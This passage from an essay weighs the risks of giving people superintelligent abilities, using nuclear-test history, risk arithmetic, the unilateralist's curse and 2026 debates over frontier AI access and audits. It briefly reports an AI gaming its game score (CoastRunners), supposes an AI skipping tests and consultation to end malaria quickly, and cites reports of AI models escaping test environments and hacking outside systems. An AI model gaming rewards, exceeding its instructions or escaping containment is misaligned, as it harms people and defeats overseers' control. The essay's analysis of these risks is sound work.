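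Where they lacked data, the physicists made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. The 1946 report of their argument still recommended more work, because the reasoning was complicated and the experimental evidence was thin. The Trinity test had already taken place in July 1945 without igniting the atmosphere.

American weapons scientists got a different calculation badly wrong in March 1954. They expected Castle Bravo, the test of a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. The bomb contained two forms of lithium. The designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 added even more. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.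 Bostrom says humanity was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about whether the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere.

The official history, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that fallout would have contaminated the inhabited islands even if the bomb had performed as predicted. It also reports that, besides the predicted yield, the designers had calculated a maximum yield for safety planning, which allowed for 15 million tons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, based safe distances for his staff on an even larger figure, which may have saved lives.

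The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive doses of radiation. Planners had decided not to evacuate their islands, partly because of an earlier test called Mike. Before Mike, in 1952, they evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll, consulted oceanographers about a possible tsunami, and commissioned a study of whether dust would cool the Earth. The explosion caused no tsunami or noticeable cooling, and they measured surprisingly little fallout, so they concluded that they had been too cautious.

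The Trinity check shows that experts can rule out a disaster if they understand the relevant physics and make pessimistic assumptions. Castle Bravo shows that they can also leave an important process out of a calculation, and can drop a precaution they still need because of one lucky result. Ogle's safety margin protected his staff from a bigger explosion, but not the islanders, because nobody had moved them.

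Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for mistakes in the argument itself. An expert's estimate is the chance of disaster if her argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the engineer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The real risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. More precise calculations would hardly reduce it. A superintelligent person might also rely on much longer arguments. If an argument has a thousand steps and she gets each right 99.99% of the time, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is wrong.

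### Orders that leave something out

The engineer might carry out her plans through an AI, which could follow her instructions in a way she didn't intend. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

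Current language models understand ordinary requests well enough that an AI asked to remove plastic from the sea would know its owner wants to keep the fish. Omissions are now a more serious danger than absurdly literal readings, because nobody can list everything they care about. Suppose an engineer tells her AI to end malaria as quickly as possible. It releases mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all their offspring inherit, and the change spreads across a continent within a few years. She had wanted it to test the mosquitoes on an island and ask the governments concerned first. The AI understood every word of her instruction, but took the request for speed as permission to skip those steps.

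She could ask to see each plan before the AI acts. This would catch many mistakes, but a ten-page summary of a plan with ten thousand steps must leave out most of the detail, and the AI might not recognise which assumption would have worried her. Nielsen argues that the amount of power an AI confers matters more than whether a human operates it. He has malicious operators in mind, but an obedient AI would magnify a kind person's mistakes too.

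### Confidence that nobody can correct

Benson-Tilsen worries that extremely intelligent people may become overconfident because they are the cleverest people around. An enhanced engineer might predict how ecosystems behave better than any biologist and still predict it badly. He adds that a close group of enhanced people might check one another's work for mistakes less, and that the rest of society might trust them too much.

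This overconfidence could come from being right most of the time. Suppose the engineer disagrees with a panel of biologists a hundred times and is right in 95 cases. She learns to ignore the panel, and its members learn to doubt themselves. But the panel is right in the other five cases, and no one can tell beforehand which cases those are. If one of them involves releasing an organism that she can't recall, her record will have made a disaster more likely.

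Good intentions may also make her impatient. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. Suppose she has designed a contagious virus that cures it, but there is a 1% chance that the virus will mutate and kill all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, as many as cancer kills in eight years. If further tests would show whether the virus is safe, she should be willing to test it for up to eight years, and much longer if she also counts future generations. But if she wrongly estimates the risk at 0.1%, she will conclude by the same reasoning that she should wait no more than ten months. The more she cares about people who are dying now, the harder it will be to keep testing a cure that she already believes is safe.

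### A hundred small risks

A risk that seems acceptable once can become very large with repetition. If the engineer makes 100 irreversible decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the total risk below 1%, she would have to reduce the risk of each decision to about 0.01%. If she could instead detect and undo nine out of ten mistakes in time, the total risk would fall from 63% to less than 10%.

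The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If all 100 decisions relied on one theory with a 1% chance of being wrong, and would succeed or fail with it, the total risk would be only 1%. Her decisions would probably share some assumptions but not all, so the total risk would be somewhere in between.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applies similar arithmetic to the survival of civilisation. If *N* people can each end it, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any year, its median remaining lifetime in years is

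ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. Adding one superintelligence with the same chance to the 3,000 biologists shortens the median by only 28 days. Sotos therefore thinks people should worry less about superintelligence and more about the dangerous tools it might use, especially biotechnology.

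This conclusion is too reassuring if a superintelligent person attempts far more than a biologist does. Sotos counts someone with three times the usual risk as three people. If the engineer made a thousand times as many equally risky decisions as a biologist, she would count as a thousand biologists, and the median would fall from 231 years to 173. But Sotos is right that tighter controls on laboratories and DNA synthesis would reduce the danger from her too, without anyone having to judge how wise she was.

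### The unilateralist's curse

If several people have such abilities, even a rare mistake becomes likely. Suppose each of the 20 most technologically advanced countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead. If the plan is in fact harmful, and each country has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that somebody acts is

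1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if everyone is unselfish and their judgement is accurate on average, because the person who most overrates the plan decides for everyone. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and usually pays too much.

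In their model, a plan has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is less than *x*, the chance that a given person wrongly approves a harmful plan is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* people who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the plan's true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

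One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse can also block good plans when any one party can veto them, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can.

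Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity. When people who want to serve the common good can each act alone, they should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. They suggest three ways to follow the principle:

- People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- Each person can allow for the fact that her decision matters only if everyone else has decided against the plan, which suggests that she has overrated it. In one version of the model, she should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, and above 1 when four could.
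- People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for instance by following existing laws or holding a vote. Someone who cannot consult the others can imagine how they would vote.

American microbiologists achieved something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause lasted until the following year, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines.

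A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, examines how much the second method achieves on its own. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a risky discovery. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, the two possible mistakes are equally serious, and each scientist's impression is right 75% of the time. If they allow for what it means to be the deciding person, those who favour publication should publish only about 15% of the time. The post's formulas then give these results:

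| How the scientists decide | Someone publishes when it is harmful | Nobody publishes when it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own impression | 99% | almost never |
| Each allows for being the deciding person | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Careful individual reasoning helps, but voting helps far more. A superintelligent person may be able to reason about the curse perfectly but have no equals to vote with.

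A common objection is that many people who acted alone did a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, complains that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also accept that the curse may have done more good than harm in societies that defer too much to authority. Their principle is most persuasive for actions like releasing an organism, where one mistake could affect everyone permanently. The number of people who could take such actions depends on who has access to uplift.

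### Does greater intelligence foresee more?

Supporters of uplift can reply that a superintelligent person would also make fewer mistakes. She might have questioned the assumption about lithium-7, or asked where CFCs go when a refrigerator leaks. This is probably true, but she would also attempt much more than Midgley did. The expected harm from her decisions in a year is

*n* × *e* × *s*

where *n* is the number of decisions, *e* is the chance that each goes wrong, and *s* is the harm if it does. Suppose a tenfold rise in ability leads her to take ten times as many decisions, each affecting ten times as many people. Her error rate must then fall by a factor of 100 just to keep the expected harm the same. If it falls by a factor of 1,000, she is ten times as safe as before, but if it falls by a factor of ten, she is ten times as dangerous.

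The stakes stop rising once a mistake could kill everyone. After that, she becomes safer if her error rate falls faster than her number of decisions rises. Suppose her first decision has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, and she learns enough from each decision to make the next one 10% less risky. The total risk is then about 9.5%, even if she keeps making decisions forever. But if the risk falls to 0.1% per decision and stays there, a thousand decisions carry a 63% chance of disaster, the same as a hundred decisions at 1%.

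Her error rate might stop falling because some mistakes come from missing facts rather than poor reasoning. If 0.9 percentage points of her initial 1% error rate come from bad reasoning and 0.1 from facts that nobody has observed, reasoning a thousand times better would reduce the rate only to about 0.1%. She would be ten times as reliable, but her power may have grown a thousandfold.

Errors should fall quickly in fields like chip design and programming, where engineers know the rules, can test easily and soon see the results. They fall more slowly in systems where small differences grow. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. Ecosystems and economies may be even harder to predict, because living things adapt and people change their behaviour when they hear the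 forecast.

A superintelligent person could learn more by building better instruments and running better experiments, and she might be unusually good at recognising what she didn't know. She could keep her plastic-eating bacterium in a sealed tank for several years before trying it in one harbour. She could also make it depend on a nutrient that the open sea lacks, so that it would die if she stopped feeding it. Cleaning the sea this way would take much longer, but if she had forgotten that the bacterium could also eat plastic pipes, it might destroy the plumbing in only one town.

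## Is it safer to enhance one person, a chosen few or everyone?

Giving superintelligent abilities to more people creates more chances for misuse and error, but it also strengthens the checks on each person. A careful engineer might test her plastic-eating bacterium in one harbour for years, but if a thousand people had her abilities, at least one of them might skip the tests. If she were the only one with those abilities, nobody could stop her when she was wrong or turned against everyone else.

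### How the risk grows with numbers

Suppose *n* people have such abilities, and each has an independent chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

When the total risk is small, it is close to *n* × *q*, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. If ten people each have a 1% chance, the total is 9.6%. A screening method that halved each person's chance would reduce the total to 4.9%. But if the organisers then felt safe enough to admit twenty people, the total would rise back to 9.5%. Halving the group reduces the total about as much as halving each person's risk, and is probably much easier than finding people who are twice as safe.

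*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the same reasoning to biology. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and argues that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number. AI assistants could increase the number by orders of magnitude. If ten times as many people had the ability, each would have to be ten times as safe to keep the total risk the same. Because of the unilateralist's curse, even people without malicious intent could cause harm.

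### When people can stop one another

The formula leaves out the possibility that people with superintelligent abilities would protect everyone else from each other. One of them might notice another's secret laboratory or find the flaw in a colleague's plan. Suppose that each of the others has an independent chance *d* of stopping any given attempt. The attempt succeeds only if all *n* − 1 of them fail, so the total risk becomes

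1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *d*)^(*n*−1))^*n*

Each additional enhanced person might do harm, but might also stop others from doing it. Suppose each person has a small chance *q* of attempting harm, and each of the others has a chance *d* of stopping them. The risk then rises until there are about 1/*d* people, and falls after that. If *d* is 10%, the risk is highest with about ten people.

Some attempts may be impossible to stop, however, because the harm spreads too fast or nobody recognises the mistake. The table assumes that each person has a 0.1% chance of attempting something catastrophic:

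| People | Nobody can stop an attempt | Each other person has a 10% chance of stopping it | The same, but 1% of attempts are unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.0003% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 0 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 9.5% |

Enhancing ten thousand people is far safer than enhancing one if the guards can stop every attempt to do harm, but almost a hundred times as dangerous if just one attempt in a hundred gets past them all. The best number therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence, which varies by field. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, although many owners will install it late. Biological defence is slower. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within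 100 days of its detection.

The model also assumes that the guards are independent and willing to act, which a close-knit group of enhanced people might not be. If they had all learned from the same teachers or AI, a plan that seemed safe to its inventor would probably seem safe to the others too. They might rather share power with a colleague who was taking over than stop her.

### A single trusted person

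Enhancing only one person keeps *n* as low as possible. The organisers could spend years selecting and preparing her, and with no rivals she could take her time over every decision. But *q* is probably higher for someone whom nobody can check. If she had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe alone, and ten people who watched each other had a 1% chance each, the two options would be about equally risky, even if the ten never stopped an attempt.

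It would also be difficult to stop at one person. The people who enhanced her would know how to do it again, and governments that learned of her would have strong reasons to copy the method, steal it or attack before she became too powerful. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects the idea for AI in his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not led to safe outcomes in the past. He has a commercial interest in selling AI to everyone, but the history of rulers with few constraints mostly supports him.

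Starting with one person makes more sense as a trial. If her gains were small enough that ordinary institutions could still stop her, doctors could learn from her case before they enhanced anyone else. The trial would have to end, or others would have to join it, before she became too capable for those institutions to stop.

### Choosing a few

Members of a screened group could keep some check on one another, without dangerous abilities being in millions of hands. The group's safety would depend on who applied as well as on the test. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 candidates are dangerous, and that a test rejects 80% of the dangerous candidates and 20% of the others. It lets through 20 dangerous people and 7,920 others, so the dangerous share falls from 1% to 0.25%. If fierce competition meant that half the candidates were dangerous, the same test would let through 1,000 dangerous people and 4,000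 others, and a fifth of the chosen group would be dangerous.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that the first people to use any kind of enhancement, like the first volunteers for emulation, may be unusually reckless, selfish or overconfident. Parents who choose it for their children may want to recruit them to a cause, and governments that permit it despite international pressure may ignore other safety rules too. A ban that people could easily evade might make this worse by deterring only cautious people.

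The organisers would also need good evidence about each candidate. Questionnaires are weak evidence, since even honest people in the experiment with real money behaved worse as they gained power. A long record of using authority well is probably better, but people change. The American armed forces screen everyone who handles nuclear weapons and keep monitoring them afterwards. In the mid-1970s they removed about 5,000 of nearly 120,000 people from this work each year, for reasons such as drug abuse and poor discipline, although all had passed the initial screening.

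A commander can take away a soldier's access to a missile, and a company can cancel a person's access to its AI, but nobody can easily reverse the enhancement of a brain. Screening people before enhancement therefore has to be much more accurate than screening them for access to AI. With genetic enhancement, the person can't be screened because they don't exist yet. The authorities could only screen the parents, which would mean letting officials decide who may have enhanced children.

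The people who screen candidates may gain more power than those they select. A president might favour loyal supporters, and a company might favour its own staff. One remedy is to let a broad committee exclude clearly unsuitable people and then draw lots among the rest, so that no faction can be sure of getting its candidate in. From 1268, Venice chose its head of state through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, partly to stop any one family from controlling the result.

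Researchers could instead keep a method secret and offer it only to people working on AI safety. Restricting it would be extremely hard if the method was cheap and useful, because everyone who learned of it would want it for themselves or their children. It might be easier if the method had a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most committed people would accept. But keeping the secret would take effort away from the research and drive off people who wanted to publish. It would also give more power to the few leaders who decided what everyone else could know.

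### Everyone at the same pace

If everyone's abilities rose together, the engineer would gain no advantage over her neighbours. Police, judges and safety inspectors would become more capable at the same rate as the people they supervise, so society's controls would be less likely to fail. No one would have a lead to defend, and people would have less reason to attack each other.

Enhancing everyone at once would preserve the balance of power between people, but it might make attack easier relative to defence. If eight billion people could each cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop, each person's chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 800 billion to keep the total risk under 1%. No method of education or moral enhancement is likely to be that reliable. Equal enhancement is therefore safe only up to the level at which a person acting alone could do irreparable damage.

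It would also be hard to keep everyone at the same pace. Embryo editing can help only children not yet born, implants require surgeons, and some people would refuse enhancement. An international rule could forbid anyone to take the next step until, say, 90% of those who wanted the last one had received it. Progress would then depend on the slowest clinics in the poorest countries, and each delay would give richer people another reason to skip ahead.

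AI could reach everyone much faster, but giving everyone the same model does not give them equal power. Someone with more computers can run more copies of it for longer. Suppose a company shares half of its computing power equally among a billion users and keeps the other half for itself. It then has a billion times as much as any one user, so if each user can run one copy, the company's leaders can have a billion copies working together.

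### Open access

Benson-Tilsen assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that anyone who wants intelligence amplification will be able to get it. He thinks restricting access would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught. He sees a strong moral reason for inventors to share a method immediately, though he doesn't believe they must always do so. He adds that a group which kept the method for itself would provoke a justified conflict with everyone else. The case for sharing is strongest for genetic methods, because parents already use embryo screening to reduce the risk of disease. He thinks society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early development is over.

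He also considers open access a harder test of his wider argument, because supporters can easily conclude that enhancement is safe if they assume only good people will be enhanced. The case for amplification is much stronger if it lowers the risk from AI even when anyone can have it.

This reasoning is persuasive for gains of 30 or 50 IQ points. Millions of people are already at that level, so one more adds little to the damage a lone individual could do. It doesn't apply to superintelligence, where even one more person could be a serious danger. Some methods are also easier to restrict than others. Many clinics might learn to edit embryos, but the most capable AI still needs large data centres, which governments can find and regulate.

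Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open technology would probably make brain emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. With published methods and code, many groups could develop emulations at about the same time and outsiders could look for faults in the code, but thieves could also use it to run stolen emulations. They see some reasons to think that computers can be secured, so they tentatively favour open research and open-source software. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

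That was in 2014, and good security is now harder to take for granted. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that AI models from several leading companies escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked into outside systems. Engineers can repair the faults and use AI to look for more, so these incidents do not prove that computers are unavoidably insecure. But until engineers have done that, the argument for publishing everything is weaker than it was.

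Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, expects the early work to be open source and sees no threat of large-scale violence. It argues that a malicious emulation would be easy to find because it would use an extraordinary amount of electricity and have to acquire suspicious quantities of hardware. This argument is reasonable while one emulation needs a whole data centre. It would be weaker if computers became much cheaper, or if the emulation spread across thousands of hijacked machines whose owners paid for the power.

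Open research might also help AI developers, because partial models of the brain could show them how it learns long before anyone can run a whole human mind. A secret project would avoid this, but might be too small and isolated to solve such a difficult problem.

When the evidence is unclear, keeping enhancement methods private at first has some advantage, because a laboratory can publish them later but cannot make them secret again once it has. However, people who benefit from a lead may keep finding reasons to wait, so someone else should have the authority to end the restriction.

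### Access to the best AI in late 2026

AI companies already have to choose between wide and narrow access. In a July 2025 letter quoted by PPC Land, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", and his 2026 essay describes a balance of power as the foundation of safety. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that people can run on their own computers. Chan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta would also give developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2.

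A year earlier, Zuckerberg had acknowledged that complete openness carries risks and said Meta must be careful about what it open-sources, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. But a company that runs a model on its own computers keeps control of it, however many people use it. If billions of people relied on one company's agents for advice, its leaders could influence all of them with a single update. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* raises the related objection that Meta's promise conflicts with its record on privacy and on competing for people's attention.

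Anthropic has recently moved toward narrower access. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he says the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Restricting both public and internal use matters because a company that withheld a model from the public but used it freely itself would widen its own lead.

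One company's restraint has a limited effect. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A rival may therefore soon offer a dangerous ability that Anthropic withholds.

Misuse classifiers offer a compromise between open and restricted access. A company can let almost anyone use a model for medicine or programming but refuse requests to design a virus. This lowers *q* without requiring anyone to judge a user's character. It works only while the company controls the computers running the model, because someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Enhanced brains have no equivalent, because nobody could give the engineer a superhuman understanding of biology and reliably prevent her from thinking about weapons.

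A more specialised case arose in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not have the same weaknesses. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

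The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the fact that the two companies found weaknesses independently supports her argument. If five more groups each had a 10% chance per month of finding the same weaknesses, the chance that none had done so after six months would be about 4%.

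Restricting the findings therefore mainly gives engineers time, which is valuable here because they have safer algorithms ready to install. Goldwasser's argument would be much weaker for a discovery about how to make a virus more deadly, because people can't replace their immune systems the way a bank can replace its encryption. For such discoveries, it may be better not to do the research until a defence exists.

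### Dividing authority

Institutions can limit what one person can do alone, whoever has superintelligent abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American ships were trying to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, which its captain could launch if the political officer agreed. Both men consented, but Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

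Dividing authority between two people was not enough, because both were in the same overheated submarine and neither knew whether a war had started. Requiring approval from several people is most useful when they have different information and loyalties. If the engineer needed permission to release an organism, three of her friends would be a much weaker check than a rival scientist, a judge and a representative of the people who lived nearby.

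The number of approvals required also matters. Suppose five people judge a plan independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If all five must approve, they let through only 1 in 100,000 harmful plans, but they block 41% of good ones. If three approvals are enough, they let through about 0.9% of harmful plans and block the same share of good ones. A society could reasonably require unanimity for actions it can never undo and a majority for the rest.

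These rules need something physical to enforce them, because the engineer could ignore a committee that had only her promise to obey it. The committee would have a better chance of restraining her if other people controlled the large computers, laboratories and factories she needed to carry out her plans, as with the defences against AI-enabled coups.

### Outside audits

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own rules. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them employee-like access to its models. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every frontier company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he also wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests.

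Legal requirements would be much better than voluntary audits. A company can end a voluntary arrangement when the auditors find something embarrassing, and auditors who know this may hesitate to complain. Amodei also proposes letting governments block a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its public release. Otherwise, a company could comply with a ban on sales and still keep the model for itself.

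Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports these proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He expects disputes about when to block a model, because researchers are not yet good at measuring the risks, but he trusts governments more than companies to weigh the public interest. A government with this power would need supervision too, because regulation meant to prevent the concentration of power would cause it if the government could stop everyone else's AI while its own agencies secretly used the best models.

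### Agreements before anyone has a lead

The room for bargaining shrinks quickly as one rival pulls ahead. Suppose the winner of a contest between two rivals gets everything, the loser gets nothing, and each values a share *s* of the world at √*s*. A rival with a chance *p* of winning will prefer a guaranteed share to the contest only if that share is larger than *p*². When the two are evenly matched, each will accept anything above 25%, so they can agree on many divisions. Once one has a 90% chance of winning, she will refuse anything below 81%. At 99%, she will refuse anything below about 98%, which leaves very little to bargain over.

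In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs to international control, but only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither side trusted the other enough to accept its timetable, and the plan failed. An agreement before 1945 might have been easier in one respect, because nobody had bombs to surrender. Both countries would still have had to reveal secret research during a war.

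Cheating is another problem for agreements about AI. In a June 2026 post quoted by Quartz (2026), Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a developer who carried on while others paused could gain the lead. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the developer should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety standards. A developer who reported a danger would therefore not fall behind, but one who hid a failed test would still benefit.

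Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably require years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants an early pause, then serious negotiations, and a cautious return to development if those fail. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He does support coordinating with China on safety and continuing to limit chip exports. Their disagreement is partly about whether stopping first would persuade China to negotiate or encourage it to catch up.

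To hold the winner to an agreement, the parties could place inspectors in one another's data centres and design the largest computers to run only with approval from several countries. They would need to install these controls while they still depended on one another for chips, money or security, because a person who was already superintelligent might find a way around the controls or no longer need the computers.

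## What is owed to the people who are enhanced and to those who are not?

Suppose the safeguards prevent any catastrophe, and the engineer cures malaria, makes clean energy cheap and never threatens anyone. Other people could still have a fair complaint, because their safety depends on her goodwill and nobody asked whether they accepted the risk. She might also have a fair complaint if she agreed to a procedure she could not understand beforehand, or if her supervisors later take her abilities away.

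### Living under a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he revives a Roman idea of freedom, on which a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The master may let him go where he likes and never punish him, but the slave depends on the master's permission and has to keep him in a good mood. In Pettit's terms, one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices as she pleases, without having to answer to anyone, even if she never does. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has this power over a person.

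Isaiah Berlin defended the more familiar view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On that view, the engineer takes away no one's freedom until she stops somebody from doing something. On Pettit's view, she dominates everyone as soon as she can overrule them and they cannot stop her. Her neighbours would have good reason to flatter her and to avoid subjects that set off her quick temper, even if she had never harmed anyone.

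Critics of Pettit reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master is 99.99% certain to leave the slave alone, they see little difference between the slave and a free man. Pettit answers that, on their view, the slave could make himself freer by flattering the master, since flattery makes interference less likely. This implication seems wrong, because someone who must flatter another person to be left alone is not free.

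Another objection is that nobody is ever completely free in Pettit's sense, because enough people could always join forces to oppress a minority. But the engineer would only have to change her mind, whereas a majority has to organise itself, and some of its members may refuse to take part.

Pettit objects to only some kinds of power. A tax office interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if they control it through elections and courts. The engineer could likewise keep her abilities without dominating anyone if other people could reliably stop her.

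People want other things besides freedom from domination. A parent whose child has malaria would probably rather take a cure from an unaccountable benefactor than have none. But the engineer can choose how she helps. If she publishes the recipe for a vaccine, any competent factory can make it without her. She may save as many lives by keeping the recipe secret and giving the doses away, but every country would then depend on her goodwill for its supply.

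### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

Whoever enhances the engineer exposes the whole world to some risk. A rule against endangering others without their consent would forbid this, but it would also forbid driving. Unanimous consent is impossible in practice. If only one in a million of the world's 8.2 billion people refused, that would still be 8,200 people, and young children and future generations could not answer. Not enhancing the engineer would also harm people, such as those who die of diseases that the engineer would have cured.

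The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less demanding rule, that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving more or less meets this standard. A pedestrian might be hit by a car, but she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and drivers must by law pass a test and carry insurance. A company that secretly enhanced its chief executive would not meet it, because most of those at risk would have no claim to the benefits and no insurer could compensate everyone for a global disaster.

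A vote is the most plausible substitute for unanimous consent, because a fair democratic decision can bind people who voted against it. However, a vote in the United States would include only about 4% of the people at risk. A treaty would include far more, although many governments that signed it would not represent their citizens. Voters can normally reverse a bad decision at the next election, so if enhancement would remove that chance, it should require much broader support than a bare majority.

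Even explicit agreement can mean little if the people giving it are not free to refuse. In February 1946 an American commodore asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there for the good of mankind. Their leader, Juda, agreed. But the islanders expected to return, they could not have known what the bombs would do, and they could hardly refuse a navy that had just conquered the region. Their descendants still have not been able to resettle the atoll permanently.

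People's use of a product is even weaker evidence. Erler and Müller cite surveys finding that more than 90% of internet users agreed to terms of service they had not read. If billions of people took the engineer's medicines, this would show that they wanted to be well, but it would be little evidence that they accepted her power.

### Buchanan's threshold

So far, the engineer has had more power than other people but no greater moral importance. Some philosophers think radical enhancement might raise the engineer's moral importance too. A being has moral standing if it matters in its own right, and its moral status is how much it matters compared with others. Most people believe that a sheep has moral standing but lower moral status than a person, so they think a firefighter should rescue a person before a sheep.

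Allen Buchanan argues that enhancement could not raise anyone above the status of a person. He set out this view in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). In a later defence, *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (2012), he bases it on two assumptions:

1. Moral status has a threshold, so anyone who reaches it has the full status.
2. The threshold is the capacity to be accountable for reasons, which means being able to justify one's conduct to others and to respond to their justifications.

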